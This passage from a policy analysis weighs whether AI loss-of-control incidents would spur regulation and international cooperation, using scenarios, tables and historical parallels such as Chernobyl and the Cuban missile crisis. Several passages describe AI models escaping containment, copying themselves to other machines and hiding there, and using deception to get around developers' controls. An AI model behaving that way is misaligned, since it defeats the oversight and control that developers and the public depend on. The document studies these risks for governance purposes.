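Western governments would complain about the secrecy, though their own laws might have allowed it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined the EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, and found that both usually require a report only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls.

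A containment failure also shows how capable a model is. If American officials learned that a Chinese model could copy itself to other machines and hide there, some would worry less about the escape than about how far China had advanced. AI Impacts lists "Sputnik moment" as a term for an event that makes a country realise a competitor has technology it lacks. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States created NASA and spent far more on science education. Of the three scenarios, a containment failure seems the most likely to speed up a rival's programme.

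| Outcome | Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | Little in China's press. Brief but intense abroad, and mostly about the cover-up | Moderate | Chinese state media report the failure in detail before foreigners do |
| **Risk perception** | Chinese specialists worry more. Foreigners mostly conclude what they already believed about AI or about China | Moderate | Americans who had dismissed the risk of losing control say this changed their minds |
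| **Domestic rules** | New technical orders to Chinese developers within months. Elsewhere, restrictions on Chinese models | Moderate for China, weak elsewhere | China issues no new requirements within a year, or Washington tightens rules for American developers and cites this case |
| **International agreements** | A dispute over whether China should have used the incident channel, and no new treaty | Moderate | China agrees to report contained failures as well as harmful ones |

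The Soviet Union also concealed the Chernobyl accident, but the fallout reached other countries, and a treaty on warnings soon followed. In this scenario nothing harmful crosses a border, so foreign governments would have a grievance but no damage of their own.

### Harm in several countries with an agreed cause

In the third scenario, AI agents spread through bank networks in the United States, China, Europe and India, and payments fail for several days. Investigators from all four agree within a month on how it happened. Every major power has suffered, but China can still blame the American company that made the agents.

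*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) concludes that no single nation could effectively manage a major loss-of-control incident without cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. A government rushing to stop AI agents could therefore start a dispute, for instance by breaking into servers in another country to delete copies of the agents there.

Wilkinson and colleagues think an economic or infrastructure crisis that hits all the major powers equally is the most likely to produce comprehensive rules. The people who would handle a banking failure also already work together, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to shocks that AI causes. Most of Norman's five conditions would hold too.

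COVID-19 is the main reason for doubt. It reached every major power, but governments argued about where it came from and competed for vaccines. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States took no part. The AI scenario assumes that governments would agree on the incident's origin, which may be the hardest condition to meet in practice.

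| Outcome | Prediction | Support | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | Very high in every affected country | Good | One of the affected governments keeps the subject out of its national press |
| **Risk perception** | Worry rises everywhere, and officials' estimates move closer together if the evidence is very strong | Moderate | Official assessments in Washington and Beijing are further apart a year later |
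| **Domestic rules** | Governments copy each other's emergency measures within weeks, then adopt similar rules on shutting agents down | Moderate | Neighbouring countries with similar damage choose unrelated measures |
| **International agreements** | A duty to warn and help within a year or two, and shared technical standards later. Limits on development remain unlikely | Moderate for warnings, weak for the rest | Two years pass without a duty to warn, or the United States and China agree to limits they can verify |

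If governments agreed to limits, they would face pressure to relax them once the incidents stopped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats a period without incidents as only weak evidence for relaxing the limits, because it shows little about whether development would be safe without them. A test based on incidents could also be manipulated, since anyone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an incident.

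### Would a crisis lead to cooperation?

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a deadlock in which the United States prefers to shield its AI companies from regulation and China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis might break this deadlock because leaders have to decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block them, and doing nothing starts to look harmful. They call this a second-best route and stress that they don't want a crisis.

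Some researchers expect a crisis to produce good rules only if governments have prepared. They recommend draft treaties with separate parts, so that negotiators can use whichever fit the event. They also want governments to give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis, arrange joint investigations so that countries can agree on the cause, and set up private contacts between officials.

Their example of a ready draft is a plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which are chemicals used in cooling. The United States had led work on the text years before governments adopted it in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. The case is good evidence that a draft saves time once politics changes, but we can learn little from it about crises because no sudden disaster preceded the agreement.

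Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, agrees that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. He is less hopeful about AI, because countries don't agree on the problem and a few companies make many of the important decisions. He draws his examples from institutions that were created, so they leave out crises that produced none.

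Some people who worry about AI doubt that a disaster would persuade anyone who didn't already have an account of the danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives one reason. An AI system that people can stop is much weaker than the superintelligence the book warns about, so a disaster involving it may seem unrelated to superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that they must hurry to build better defences.

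The experiments and surveys on belief support only part of this. Clear evidence shifted opinion on both sides in Guess and Coppock's experiments, and Chernobyl sharply changed opinion in Greece, where many people had no settled view. People can evidently become afraid of a danger without having a theory of it, but they are more likely to need one to choose a remedy. After Columbine, Americans were alarmed but couldn't agree on what had gone wrong, and no major federal gun law followed.

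That is why many writers on warning shots want explanations and proposals ready beforehand. The supplement gives the uncomfortable example of some American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq and used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it, although the attackers were based mainly in Afghanistan. According to the supplement, politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough officials were prepared. But officials who want faster development can prepare too, so preparation increases a group's influence without guaranteeing a wise response.

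Nate Soares (2022) argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that even COVID-19 had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He expected restricting AI to be far harder than banning that research, because few people defend gain-of-function work and little money depends on it.

Commenters replied that governments had managed harder things, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. One recalled a researcher's conclusion that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them, which is discouraging for AI. COVID-19 is also a weak test, because nobody has established that the pandemic began in a laboratory. The American reaction may just have been slow, since President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, but there has still been almost no international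 coordination.

Others fear that a crisis would speed up AI development. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* argues that after a pandemic that AI helped to cause, governments would turn to AI for vaccines and monitoring, and that a military shock would make them want better military AI. This is plausible, but faster development and stricter rules can follow the same event. After the Piper Alpha explosion, Britain kept producing oil but regulated production much more strictly. Budgets and laws would be better evidence of a government's response than speeches, especially if they showed whether new money went to defensive tools or to training more powerful models.

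### How well do past disasters carry over to AI?

Most of the comparative research covers democracies, many of them allies. Exceptions include the Soviet Union, which accepted the early notification treaty during the Cold War, and China, which adopted the Basel III bank rules. These cases suggest that rivals can agree on rules that demand little of them or benefit both sides. They are weak evidence of how China's government would respond to a failure it could hide, so the second scenario's predictions about China are less certain than the table's labels suggest.

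Another difference is that Germany gave no rival a military advantage by closing its reactors, whereas a country that stopped training advanced AI might. The best evidence that armed rivals can still agree to restrictions after a near-catastrophe is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. By the following August, Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline and signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

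That treaty restricted military technology, which makes it a better precedent for AI limits than anything that followed Fukushima. It banned the tests that each side could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. An AI agreement might follow the same rule, but AI training is harder to detect from a distance. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

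Swedish workers could detect fallout from Chernobyl with their own instruments, regardless of what Moscow said, but private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out. Gomez and colleagues add that a developer may see a model do something dangerous without seeing the harm that follows elsewhere, while the victims see only the harm.

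Victims and outside testers have some evidence of their own. Hugging Face analysed the attack on its systems in July 2026, and testers have caught models evading controls. But if a failure never leaves the developer's servers, there is no outside victim to examine it. Agreement on the cause is therefore less likely after an AI incident than after a reactor accident, so the third scenario, which has the best prospects for cooperation, may also be the rarest.

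Frequent small incidents could make a serious one less shocking. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that when AI systems try a little harder to escape, it won't be news, and the research on narrative numbing after COVID-19 suggests a similar effect. But American investigators did not lose interest as incidents mounted in 2026, and Balleisen linked significant reform to a series of similar crises.

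Both effects could occur together, with newspapers losing interest while regulators build a stronger case. But regulators can only build that case if somebody connects the incidents. Gomez and colleagues note that EU rules already require financial firms to combine related computer failures with the same root cause when judging how serious a problem is. SB 53 has no such provision, and the AI Act refers to harm spreading at scale but doesn't specify how to detect the pattern.
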